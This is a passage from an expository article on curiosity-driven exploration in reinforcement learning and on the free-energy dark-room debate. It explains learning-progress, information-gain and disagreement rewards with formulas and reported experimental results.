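1. The robot stores each experience as a list of numbers: its sensor readings, the motor settings it chose, and the sensor readings that followed.
2. All experiences start in one region. When a region holds more than a set number of them, the program splits it in two at some value of one sensor or motor. It picks the split that makes the outcomes within each half as similar as possible.
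3. Each region has its own predictor, which trains only on the experiences in that region, and its own list of past errors.
4. For each region, the program subtracts the average recent error from the average error a little earlier. The difference is the region's learning progress.
5. To choose an action, the robot generates a set of candidates, finds the region each would fall into, and takes the one whose region shows the most progress. Some of the time it acts at random instead.

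Written out, the learning progress of a region is

$$\frac{1}{\theta+1}\sum_{i=0}^{\theta} e(t-\tau-i) \;-\; \frac{1}{\theta+1}\sum_{i=0}^{\theta} e(t-i)$$

where $e(t)$ is the squared error at the $t$th visit to that region, $\theta$ is typically 25 and $\tau$ typically 15. Each average therefore covers 26 errors, and the two averages are 15 visits apart. The averaging protects the robot against lucky and unlucky guesses, at the cost of needing 41 errors before it has a full estimate. To avoid starting from nothing after every split, new regions inherit the list of errors from the region they came from.

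Oudeyer and colleagues first ran the algorithm on a simulated robot with two wheels, a loudspeaker and a toy. The robot had to predict its distance from the toy after each action. Sounds in one range of frequencies made the toy move at random, so the distance was unpredictable. Sounds in another range made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was always about zero. In the remaining range the toy stood still, and the distance depended on the robot's wheel speeds in a way that took some time to learn. The robot had no built-in information about these ranges, or about sound mattering more than the wheels.

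For the first 250 steps, the robot did a bit of everything. Then it made almost only the sounds that brought the toy to it. Once its prediction error for those sounds had levelled off near zero, it switched to the sounds that stopped the toy and began varying its wheel speeds. It largely avoided the sounds that made the toy move at random.

The curious robot started with the easy sounds and at first fell behind on the wheel speeds. For about 3,000 actions, a robot that acted at random had learned more about them, because a third of its actions happened to be relevant. After the switch, the curious robot spent 85 per cent of its time on the wheel speeds and soon overtook the random robot. Over 100 repetitions, it learned this part of the task about 2.6 times faster than the random robot and ended with a lower error. A third robot, which chose the actions with the largest expected error, wasted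 time where there was nothing to learn.

The curious robot also needed some random actions to find the learnable sounds. After the first split, the prediction error rose in the region that still mixed these sounds with random ones, so the robot's curiosity did not reward going there. A few random visits added enough experiences for the program to split that region again. The program could detect that the error was falling in one half only after this second split.

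### A robot dog on a play mat

The better-known experiment used a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash with its leg. The dog could not walk, but it had three ready-made movements: turning its head, bashing, and crouching to bite. It chose the settings for each, such as the direction of its head or the strength of a bash. Its three sensors detected whether a toy was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. At first it had not learned that a bite works only if there is a toy to bite.

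In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, the dog went through these stages:

1. It mixed all its movements at random and hardly ever bit or bashed anything.
2. It stopped biting and bashing, and only looked around.
3. It bit in every direction, mostly at the air.
4. It bashed in every direction, without looking at the toy it could bash.
5. It went back to looking, now mostly around one of the toys.
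6. It bit the toy that could be bitten, and often succeeded.
7. It bashed the other toy while looking at it, and often succeeded.

No one programmed this order or rewarded the dog for a successful bite. The order broadly follows the number of settings each movement has: two for looking, three for biting and four for bashing. The predictor improves sooner when a movement has fewer settings to vary.

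Each run on the real robot took most of a day, so the researchers recorded several thousand of its actions, trained a model of the play mat on them and ran 200 simulated trials. Every trial included a period in which the dog repeatedly bit the right toy, and 78 per cent included one in which it repeatedly bashed the right toy. The full sequence, with looking first and misdirected attempts before successful ones, appeared in 34 per cent. In some trials the dog concentrated on bashing before biting. Oudeyer and colleagues compare this mixture of common patterns and exceptions with the one seen in infants, some of whom crawl before they can sit. The comparison is suggestive, but the dog's developmental stages arose in a simple setup. The researchers chose its movements and sensors, and they made sure that the toys came to rest after every action so that no action affected the next.

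### A network that remembers the old error

Splitting experience into regions works with a handful of sensors and motors. It is much harder with camera images, which have thousands of values. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, replaced the regions with a neural network. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, has a world model that predicts the next observation and an error model that predicts how wrong the *previous version* of the world model would have been. The reward is

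$$r_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \varepsilon_t$$

where $g(o_t,a_t)$ is the old version's expected error for observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the current version's actual error. Both are logarithms of the mean squared error. At regular intervals, the program updates the world model on its stored observations and the error model on a queue of recent errors. Like Schmidhuber's confidence module, the error model gives the agent something to compare its latest error with.

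Hou and colleagues show that rerunning a stored copy of the old world model for comparison, though simpler, can give a negative reward even when the agent has learned something, because that particular model may have predicted well by chance. Averaging removes this effect. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that the averaged reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and that one is zero exactly when the other is. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which is more than they prove, because a lower bound doesn't guarantee that a larger reward goes with a larger gain.

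Because of the logarithm, halving an error earns the same reward whether the error was large or tiny, so an agent could in principle keep earning rewards for ever finer corrections to something it already predicts well. That did not happen in a small test with handwritten digits, in which a 0 was always followed by the same 0 and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. A rival method that subtracts an estimate of the noise took about 400 steps and gave more reward for the random digits in the meantime.

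The team then let agents explore a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 possible states and no extrinsic reward. One version had no added noise. In another, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels. In the third, standing still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. The agent with Learning Progress Monitoring visited an average of 1,348 states across the three versions, 7.6 per cent more than the next-best method. In the version without noise, it visited slightly fewer states than a method that rewards agents for reaching situations unlike those they have already met.

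An experiment with a simulated car in a valley shows the same trade-off more clearly. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each agent visited, with and without an action that produced random readings. These are the results for five of the seven methods:

| Reward | Cells visited without noise (%) | Cells visited with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
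| Disagreement among several world models | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Error in features from an inverse model | 90.9 | 12.8 |
| Distance from situations already met | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Random Network Distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 |

Learning Progress Monitoring came first of the seven with noise, although its results varied so much over five runs that its lead over the disagreement method is uncertain. It came fifth without noise. An agent that waits for evidence of improvement loses time when nothing in its environment is random.

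Hou and colleagues report that their agent scored best in four of six comparisons on Atari games. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, it reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while the other methods needed at least 40 million. The intrinsic reward shrank as the agent ran out of new situations, then jumped at around 20 million steps, when the agent entered a part of the game it had not seen.

### Estimating how far the error can still fall

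Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, reward the improvement that is still to come. They begin with a quantity that would be too expensive to compute: after each training step, the total change in the world model's error on every transition the agent has ever observed. If the agent cares about the distant future as much as the present, almost all of this cancels out when added up over its lifetime. The error on a given transition goes from one value to the next, and only the value at the time of the visit and the final value remain. Each visit is therefore worth

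$$r = E_{\text{now}}(s, a) - E_{\text{end}}(s, a)$$

where $E_{\text{now}}$ is the world model's prediction error, at the time of the visit, for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $E_{\text{end}}$ is the error it will have on the same transition at the end of training.

The final error can't be measured in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. After the world model has trained on a transition, the program measures the remaining error and trains the critic to predict it. The reward is the error before training minus the critic's estimate. On screen B, a perfect critic would predict a final surprisal of zero, so the reward would equal the raw surprisal. On the coin, it would predict 1 bit, so the reward would be zero.

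Raw error and one-step improvement are both special cases. Rewarding raw error means assuming that the error can always fall to zero, while rewarding one-step improvement means treating the error after a single training step as final.

Bhaskara and Wang compared these rewards in a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in the left half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the right half showed a new random pattern at every visit. An agent started at the border and moved for 35,000 steps. The researchers then measured the world model's error on the left half, averaged over five runs:

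| Reward | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Error above the true noise level (the agent is told it) | 1.736 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.858 |
| Random Network Distillation on the agent's position | 2.220 |
| None (random movement) | 2.348 |
| One-step improvement | 2.939 |
| Rarity of visits | 5.588 |
| Random Network Distillation on the pixels | 6.842 |
| Raw prediction error | 7.114 |

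A model that guessed an even grey for every pixel would have an error of about 7.07, so the agent rewarded for raw error had learned nothing useful about the left half.

The agent rewarded for one-step improvement did much better than that, but worse than an agent that moved at random. This is the 52/103 coin problem on a larger scale, since the program trains on a random pattern and then tests itself on the same pattern. The result is evidence against this way of estimating progress. It is weaker evidence against Schmidhuber's 1991 system, whose confidence module averaged over many errors, and against Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, because Bhaskara and Wang tested neither system.

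Within 400 steps, their critic could estimate the model's error on the random cells to within 5 per cent of the correct value. It learned this quickly because predicting how wrong the model will be is easier than predicting 200 pixels. Over the last 5,000 steps, the agent spent 71 per cent of its time in the learnable half, compared with 43 per cent for random movement. However, the grid suits the method because every random cell is equally random and all of them are on the same side, so what the critic learns about one cell applies to its neighbours. Bhaskara and Wang say they have not yet tested the method in larger environments.

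Slow learning may still be a problem. The critic is never trained on the final error, only on the error that remains after each training step. If the world model improves very slowly in some situation, that error stays high, the critic's estimate rises to match it, and the reward disappears, just as it does for noise.

### When predictions get worse

An agent's predictions can also get worse, either because the environment has changed or because the agent has forgotten something. Suppose that screen B shows ten 1s and then a 0. The agent's surprisal is 0.14 bits at the tenth look and 3.58 bits at the eleventh. If the agent measures progress as the earlier error minus the later one, as Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity does with average errors, its progress is about −3.4 bits. This negative reward drives the agent away from B when there is something new to learn there.

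Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, propose rewarding the size of the change in either direction:

$$r = \lvert e_{\text{earlier}} - e_{\text{later}} \rvert$$

Their comment, in volume 61 of the *European Journal of Neuroscience*, responds to a review by Poli and colleagues that recommended the change in prediction error as a measure of progress. Chartouny and colleagues cite machine-learning studies in which agents needed to explore more after a task changed, or when they began to forget how to do it. They argue that absolute values also fit human exploration better, but call for experiments that compare the formulas on the same task.

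If the reward is the absolute change in surprisal, an agent can earn it from noise. For example, if the agent knows that a coin lands heads three times in four, a head has a surprisal of 0.415 bits and a tail 2 bits. The changes from one toss to the next are positive as often as they are negative, so they average out to zero, but their absolute values average about 0.59 bits per toss. The agent can collect this reward indefinitely without learning anything. Comparing averages over many tosses reduces the problem but does not remove it.

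Schmidhuber had already described a variant in 1991 that largely avoids this. Another network learns the average change that training makes to the world model's *predictions* in each situation, and the reward is the absolute value of that average. Random changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average, while a consistent change in either direction is still rewarded.

Another difficulty is that neural networks often lose old skills as they train on new ones, which is why Oudeyer and colleagues gave every region its own predictor. Suppose an agent learns screen B, forgets it completely while training on something else, and then returns. If it measures progress by scoring each digit before and after learning from it, it can earn up to 1 bit of reward from B again. Forgetting B did not reduce its reward, because the agent was not looking at B at the time. An agent with too small a memory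 could cycle through the same few activities forever, earning reward for relearning each one. If reward were the absolute value of progress, the agent could also be rewarded for getting worse, once it detected the decline.

Some of this is useful, because an agent that has forgotten something it needs ought to go back and practise. A reward for compression progress would instead be calculated by testing each new predictor on the whole history. Forgetting B would then lengthen the description of the past, and the agent would lose as many bits as it could later regain by relearning B.

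## Rewarding information about how the world works

Learning progress measures learning indirectly, by the fall in an agent's prediction errors, while information gain directly measures the change in the agent's beliefs. To compute information gain, an agent needs a range of hypotheses about how its surroundings work and a probability for each, rather than a single best guess.

Let $\theta$ stand for whatever the agent does not know about the rules of its environment, such as the frequency of 1s on screen B. The agent starts with a prior, $p(\theta)$. When it takes an action $a$ and observes $o$, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, $p(\theta \mid a, o)$, by raising the probability of the hypotheses that predicted $o$ well and lowering the others. The information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

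$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\theta \mid a,o)\,\big\Vert\,p(\theta)\,\big] = \int p(\theta \mid a,o)\,\log_2 \frac{p(\theta \mid a,o)}{p(\theta)}\,d\theta$$

Tinker's robots earned a reward measured by the same divergence, but it was based on their beliefs about the present situation. Here the reward depends only on beliefs about the rules, so an agent earns no reward for seeing how a familiar coin has landed.

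An agent that is still choosing its action has to average the gain over all the observations it might make. This average is the mutual information between the observation $O$ and $\theta$. With $H$ for entropy, there are two ways to write it:

$$I(O;\theta \mid a) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid O,a) = H(O \mid a) - H(O \mid \theta,a)$$

The information an action is expected to give about the world's rules can be written in two equivalent ways. The first is the expected fall in the agent's uncertainty about the rules. The second is the agent's uncertainty about what it will see, minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the rules. An action is therefore informative if the agent can't predict the result now but could if it knew the rules. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) describes the resulting behaviour as steering toward "diverse but predictable inputs".

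### From experiments to agents

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces expected information gain to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who in 1956 proposed valuing an experiment by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty about an unknown quantity. Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, applied the idea to an agent whose actions have partly random results. They treated the agent's actions as experiments and used reinforcement learning to find the action sequences with the largest expected information gain.

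A decade later, Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi, who were studying what attracts human attention, named the divergence between beliefs before and after an observation "Bayesian surprise". *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) shows that, for a learner that applies Bayes' rule exactly, average Bayesian surprise equals Lindley's expected information gain. Unlike surprisal, which measures how improbable an observation is, Bayesian surprise depends on how much the observation changes the agent's beliefs.

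Sequences of actions matter because an agent may have to pass through somewhere uninformative to reach somewhere informative. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, define the value of an action as its immediate expected information gain plus the expected value of the situation it leads to. They prove that an agent that always takes the action of highest value learns as much as possible, on average, in the time it has. The calculation is rarely practical because each further step of planning multiplies the computation by the number of actions times the number of possible observations. With three screens and two digits, planning ten looks ahead means following about 60 million branches.

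### Splitting a bit into information and noise

Before the first look at screen B, the agent's expected surprisal is 1 bit. Part of this is noise, the uncertainty about the digit that would remain even if the agent knew the true frequency of 1s. Averaged over all frequencies from 0 to 100 per cent, the noise is 0.721 bits. The remaining 0.279 bits are the expected information gain.

Screen A has neither noise nor information. On screen C, the coin, the expected 1 bit is all noise. An agent rewarded for information gain therefore starts with B, for the same reason a person would.

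The table compares three rewards for B, which shows a 1 every time:

| Look at screen B | Surprisal (bits) | One-step learning progress (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.000 | 0.415 | 0.279 |
| Second | 0.585 | 0.170 | 0.104 |
| Third | 0.415 | 0.093 | 0.054 |
| Tenth | 0.138 | 0.012 | 0.006 |

An agent's total past reward from these gains does not measure how much it now knows. Suppose that B had shown a 1 and then a 0. The first look would have earned 0.279 bits and the second 0.383, because a 0 would have been less expected by then. But the two digits shift the agent's beliefs in opposite directions, so the posterior after both is only 0.180 bits from the original prior. Sun and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation with 1,000 samples, where the sum of the one-step gains kept rising while the distance from the prior went up and down. They point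 out that information gains add up only in expectation, which is enough for planning.

Information gain also depends on which hypotheses the agent can consider. If a fourth screen alternated between 0 and 1, an agent that assumed the digits were independent would soon conclude that they were random, with each appearing half the time. Its information gain would shrink towards zero, and it would leave without discovering the alternating pattern.

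### A belief about every weight

Using Bayes' rule to find the exact posterior over a neural network's weights requires an integral over every possible setting of those weights, which is generally impossible to compute. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) replaces the exact posterior with a simpler distribution. Its world model represents each weight as an independent bell curve, storing a mean and a standard deviation for each. The method is called variational inference, and it chooses the distribution of this simple form that comes closest to the true posterior.

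After each transition, the program works out how the bell curves would change if the model trained on that transition. It then adds the divergence between the new and old curves to the extrinsic reward:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{extrinsic}} + \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,q(\theta;\phi_{t+1})\,\big\Vert\,q(\theta;\phi_t)\,\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of means and standard deviations, $q$ is the distribution they describe, and $\eta$ sets the strength of curiosity. In practice, the program divides each divergence by a typical recent value, which keeps the scale of the reward steady as learning slows.

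Houthooft and colleagues tested the information reward on three simulated control tasks: driving a car out of a valley, swinging a pole upright and making a robot run forward. The tasks themselves gave no reward until the agent reached a goal. An agent that explored by adding random noise to its movements almost never succeeded, and one rewarded for squared prediction error also did badly. Agents given the information reward reached the goal in most cases.

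The same paper links information gain to compression progress. If the approximate posterior were exact, compression progress would be the same divergence as information gain, but with the two distributions swapped. The team tried both versions and noticed no significant difference.

VIME takes a lot of computation because every reward requires a forward and a backward pass through the network (*VASE*, 2019). Rewarding surprisal gave worse results in earlier experiments but ran faster. VIME also treats the network's weights as independent, which limits its exploration. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) kept VIME's reward but used a richer posterior, and exploration improved considerably on all three tasks tested. VIME's world models were also small, with at most two hidden layers of 64 units, and their inputs were short lists of numbers such as positions and speeds.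 *Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model* (2018) moved the reward calculation into a world model's compressed representation of its observations.

### Five models that disagree

Another way to estimate ignorance is to train several world models and see where they disagree. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained five, each from different starting weights and on a different random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

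$$r_t = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big\lVert f_i(x_t,a_t) - \bar f(x_t,a_t)\big\rVert^2$$

where $f_i$ is the prediction of the $i$th model and $\bar f$ is the average of all five. In unfamiliar situations the models make different guesses. With enough data they converge, even on noise, because the best single guess for a random outcome is its average. Five models that had watched screen C for long enough would all predict one half. They would be wrong at every toss, but they would agree, so the reward would be close to zero. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (2021) describes this variance as an approximation of Bayesian surprise.

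The formula doesn't include the next observation, so the agent can work out the reward before it acts. The program can also calculate how a small change in the action would change the reward, and adjust the policy accordingly, without trial and error.

In Burda and colleagues' maze with the television, the disagreement agent learned to find the goal better than one rewarded for prediction error, but the two did about equally well without the television. Pathak and colleagues then gave a real robot arm three objects on a table and no task. After 700 interactions, they tested the arm on objects it had never handled. The disagreement policy touched an object in about 67 per cent of its actions, compared with 17 per cent for random actions and 1 per cent for a policy rewarded for prediction error. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the disagreement policy learned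 by the direct method and the prediction-error policy by trial and error. In simulation, the direct method alone made learning about ten times faster.

An ensemble avoids VIME's calculations but needs more models. *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists 26.47 million parameters for the ensemble and 2.65 million for a single world model. The models' predictions also disagree on noise until the models have trained on enough of it, which may be why random readings cut the disagreement agent's coverage from 91 to 61 per cent in Hou and colleagues' car experiment.

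Disagreement also ignores how reliable an observation is. If the agent's ignorance and the noise both follow bell curves, the expected information gain from one measurement is

$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{ignorance}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}\right)$$

Suppose the variance due to ignorance is 1 in each of two places, but the noise has a variance of 5 in one and 0.01 in the other. A measurement yields 0.13 bits in the noisy place and 3.33 bits in the quiet one. The ensemble's predictions vary equally in both places, so the agent gets the same reward for either measurement.

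Later work has given these estimates a firmer theoretical basis. *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (2023) proves that, with noise of this kind, the information gain is at most a sum of the model's epistemic uncertainties. Its algorithm plans routes through situations where that uncertainty is high. According to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a novelty reward, which is a bonus for rarely visited situations, can also count as information gain if the agent is learning how common each observation is rather than what its actions do.

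### Using a model that learns without retraining

In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues at Google (2026) asked whether an in-context learner's predictions could supply a curiosity reward without retraining the network along the way, which would take less computation. An in-context learner is a neural network that improves its predictions within an episode by reading what has happened so far, while its weights stay fixed.

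In their setup, the rules $\theta$ differ from one episode to the next. The researchers train the network on many episodes of random actions and then freeze it. If the training is ideal, the network's predictions match those of an exact Bayesian predictor that averages over every possible $\theta$. The network doesn't output a probability distribution over $\theta$, so the reward must be calculated from its predictions alone. The designer can remove observations from the network's input to see how its predictions change.

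Their result about surprisal is the same split as on screen B, and it holds for any exact Bayesian predictor:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(o)\big]}_{\text{expected surprisal}} = \underbrace{I(O;\theta)}_{\text{information gain}} + \underbrace{H(O \mid \theta)}_{\text{aleatoric entropy}}$$

Expected surprisal is by definition the entropy of the observation. Mutual information is that entropy minus the entropy that remains when $\theta$ is known, so expected surprisal is the sum of mutual information and this remaining entropy, which is noise. The noise term does not shrink as the agent learns. If the network's predictions differ from those of an ideal Bayesian model, expected surprisal includes a third term that measures the difference. An agent rewarded for surprisal will then also seek out situations where its predictions are far from the ideal.

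### Why predictions are not enough in general

The team's main negative result concerns environments in which the present state affects what happens next. There, no reward that uses a finite number of the network's predictions equals the information gain, on average, in every environment. A lamp shows why:

1. At each tick, the lamp switches between on and off with a fixed probability $\theta$, which is below one half.
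2. One agent knows that $\theta$ is 0.25. Another thinks that it is either 0.1 or 0.4, with equal odds.
3. Both agents give a 25 per cent chance of a switch at the next tick. Any reward based on this prediction alone is the same for both, on average.
4. The first agent has nothing to learn. The second can expect to gain 0.091 bits from the next tick.

Predictions about two ticks would distinguish these agents, because the second assigns a higher probability to two switches in a row. But for any finite number of ticks $n$, another pair of priors agrees on every prediction about those ticks and still differs in information gain. The probability of any sequence of $n$ ticks depends only on the averages of $\theta, \theta^2, \ldots, \theta^n$. The information gain also depends on the average entropy of a switch, which no finite list of those averages determines.

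The theorem rules out a reward that is exactly right everywhere. It doesn't establish how large the error must be, and in the lamp example the difference between such pairs shrinks as the reward covers more ticks.

Elmoznino and colleagues propose a reward of their own, $r^{\text{sum}}$. At the end of an episode, the network predicts everything that followed a given observation, once with that observation in its input and once with it hidden. The reward is the total improvement in the log probabilities. On average, this equals the information gain with two corrections:

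- It is too low by whatever the later observations would have made redundant. This error disappears as episodes get longer.
- It is too high by whatever the observation reveals about the *next state* when the rules are already known. This error stays.

The second error recreates a mild noisy-TV problem. Even when an agent knows that the lamp switches one time in ten, seeing the lamp now helps it predict the next tick. The agent therefore receives a reward of about 0.21 bits per tick for watching, although it has nothing left to learn. Scoring only the distant future would reduce this error, but removing it would require both an infinitely long gap and an infinitely long episode. Sequence models also predict poorly across long stretches of missing observations.

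### Experiments whose outcomes don't depend on the present state

The approach is more promising in Bayesian experimental design, where an outcome depends on $\theta$ and the action but not on the present state, as with the three screens. Once the rules are known, one outcome gives no information about the next, so the error that produced the lamp's reward is zero. The average of $r^{\text{sum}}$ then approaches the information gain from below as the episode gets longer.

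The program can also compute one-step learning progress. It has the network predict how probable the same outcome would be if the agent repeated the action, then compares this probability with the network's original prediction. On average, this reward is at least as large as the information gain, which therefore lies between the two rewards.

At the first look at screen B, learning progress is 0.415 bits and the information gain is 0.279. The expected value of $r^{\text{sum}}$ is 0.082 bits if one more look follows and 0.223 if ten do. Learning progress gets closer to the information gain only because both go to zero. In the earlier example, after 50 heads in 100 tosses, the next toss gave 0.014 bits of learning progress and 0.007 of information gain, so the reward was still twice as large as it should be.

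Elmoznino and colleagues tested the rewards on three tasks of this kind:

| Task | What is hidden | Actions per episode | Source of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function estimation | A random surface over a square | 26 | Half of 64 tiles give readings with a noise variance of 5 |
| Mastermind | One of 279,936 colour codes | 8 | Random colours replace one colour in the agent's guesses |
| Alchemy | How 6 potions change 108 types of stone | 5 | One type of stone gives random results |

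In function estimation, policies trained on $r^{\text{sum}}$ or on learning progress did as well as a policy trained directly on the test score. The policy trained on surprisal did worse than random choice, and its test score fell during training while its reward rose. Among 1,000 randomly generated episodes, the tenth with the highest surprisal concentrated on the noisy tiles, while the tenth with the highest $r^{\text{sum}}$ avoided them.

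Mastermind and Alchemy allow a cleaner comparison because each was tested with and without noise. Without noise, surprisal was among the best rewards in both games, and in Mastermind it did as well as training directly on the task. With noise, it did worse than random choice in both games, while the other two rewards still performed well.

All three tasks are small, and the present state does not affect the outcome in any of them, so the experiments do not show how much the lamp's error would matter in a maze or a video game. The frozen network is another weakness, because it learned from random actions and a policy that looks for informative data may reach situations the network predicts badly.

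The split of surprisal into information and noise also explains why prediction-error rewards have had mixed results. In a deterministic game, the noise term is zero, so an ideal predictor's expected surprisal equals its information gain. Noise is also harmless when it adds the same amount to every action's expected surprisal. In any other environment, prediction error measures the information gain a curious agent seeks only if the agent can subtract the noise.

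## Curiosity in theories where the brain minimises prediction error

In the systems described so far, a designer added a reward to make an agent explore. Some neuroscientists and philosophers think the brain needs no such reward, because everything it does serves the single aim of keeping prediction error low. That aim at first seems opposed to curiosity.

### Perceiving and acting to reduce surprise

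Predictive processing is a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct itself. It can remove an error through perception, by changing the prediction to fit the input, or through action, by changing the input to fit the prediction. Someone who expects a warm room and feels cold can conclude that a window is open, or can close the window.

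The free-energy principle, due to the neuroscientist Karl Friston, extends this idea to all living things. As Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, explain it, an organism survives only by keeping its states within certain bounds, so it has to keep its average surprisal low over the long term. It usually can't calculate surprisal directly, because that would mean considering every possible cause of what it senses. It can, however, minimise a quantity called variational free energy:

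$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,q(s)\,\big\Vert\,p(s \mid o)\,\big] - \log p(o)$$

Here $o$ is the observation, $s$ is its hidden cause, $q(s)$ is the organism's current belief about that cause, and $p$ is its model of the world. The last term is the surprisal. The divergence is never negative, so $F$ is never smaller than the surprisal. Perception reduces the divergence by improving the belief, while action reduces the surprisal by changing the observation. Baltieri and Buckley (2019) note in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference* that, under simplifying assumptions, minimising $F$ amounts to minimising a weighted sum of prediction errors.

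### The dark-room objection

If an animal's only aim is low surprisal, it should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Animals do not do this, and people find such rooms unbearable after a while.

The three-screen example gives the same result. Only screen A, which the agent already knows, produces no surprisal, so an agent that minimises surprisal watches A. Planning further ahead does not change its choice, because learning about B never lowers the surprisal of watching A.

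### Why a dark room might be surprising

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is the best-known reply. It is written as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston distinguishes $H(s)$, the variability of the sensory input, from $H(s \mid m)$, the average surprisal of that input for a creature with model $m$. A dark room has a low $H(s)$, but it is surprising to humans because evolution and learning have given them a model that predicts a changing, stimulating world. Some cave animals have evolved to expect darkness, and they stay in it.

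Inherited expectations can explain why an agent leaves screen A, or why a creature leaves the dark room, but they don't make it curious. If the agent's inherited model gives only a 1 per cent chance of being at A, being there has a surprisal of 6.6 bits. But the same model determines where the agent goes next. If it predicts a life spent watching coin tosses, the agent will go to the coin.

In the dialogue, Thornton objects that almost any behaviour minimises surprise under some model. He imagines four robots that film football and see the same blob of pink pixels. One expects images to consist of blobs, so it does nothing. Another expects fine texture, so it wanders off and ends up in front of a tartan flag. A third crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edge. The last has a model of football, recognises the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers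 that only one model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that selection favours it. Clark is not convinced, because many species share a woodland and each is adapted to it in its own way.

In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) pose a dilemma for the claim that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't linger there. Either the claim is false, because people make no such predictions, or it is trivial, because a matching prediction could explain any behaviour. They compare the claim to B. F. Skinner's explanation that people talk to themselves because doing so is "self-reinforcing". Noam Chomsky objected that such an explanation fits anything a person might do.

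Hunger doesn't solve the problem by itself either. Sun and Firestone cite the philosopher Colin Klein, who points out that someone lying in the dark could predict perfectly well that they would get hungrier and then die. Predicting that they will drink doesn't ensure that a thirsty person drinks, because they could remove the error by dropping the prediction instead. The theory could make "I drink when I'm thirsty" impossible to revise, but people do revise it when they fast or go on hunger strike.

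### Optimism, falling error and the long run

Two groups of researchers replied in the same journal. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue in *Controlled Optimism* that the brain's predictions are biased towards good outcomes. An animal's body keeps predicting adequate blood sugar during a famine, so the error remains until the animal eats. Whether the brain revises a prediction or acts on it depends on precision, the confidence it places in that prediction. In a hunger striker, political expectations temporarily have higher precision than bodily ones.

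In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone added a drip and a thermostat to the dark room. This "Homeostatic Room" fulfils every bodily prediction, yet people would still want to leave. Optimistic predictions could also include seeing friends and going on hikes, but then what counts as optimistic depends on what a person wants, and predictive processing was supposed to replace wants with predictions. Pessimistic predictions are also a problem, because someone who predicts that they will drink too much tonight may ask friends to stop them, whereas a brain that acts to fulfil its predictions should make them drink more.

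In a reply more relevant to curiosity, Van de Cruys and colleagues also argue that people are drawn to rich environments partly because they expect their errors to fall there. Several earlier papers, cited in *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* (Yanagisawa and Honda, 2025), link falling free energy to positive feeling. On this view, pleasure depends on how fast error falls, whatever its level. This is learning progress presented as a theory of emotion, so it leads the agent to screen B, and Sun and Firestone's rejoinder does not address it. But it also changes the agent's aim, because an agent that wants only low error has no reason to seek out high error so that it can enjoy the fall.

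Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue in *Curious Inferences* that an agent that leaves the dark room accepts more error now, but learns to control its surroundings and so has less error later. Sun and Firestone object that "later" could mean a day, a lifetime or the history of a species. They also ask why a terminally ill person would take an exciting trip, when so little time is left to benefit from better predictions.

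The three screens show that this reply depends on the agent acting on what it learns. Suppose the agent will eventually have to watch B for 1,000 looks. Watching it earlier does not reduce the total surprisal, because the same surprise just comes sooner. Exploration can lower the total only if what the agent learns changes what it does, for example by helping it choose the more predictable of two unknown screens.

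The dispute continues. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith repeats the dark-room objection in a recent book, and a review of the textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* answers him with much the same reply that Friston gave in 2012, that surprise always depends on a particular model.

### The two parts of expected free energy

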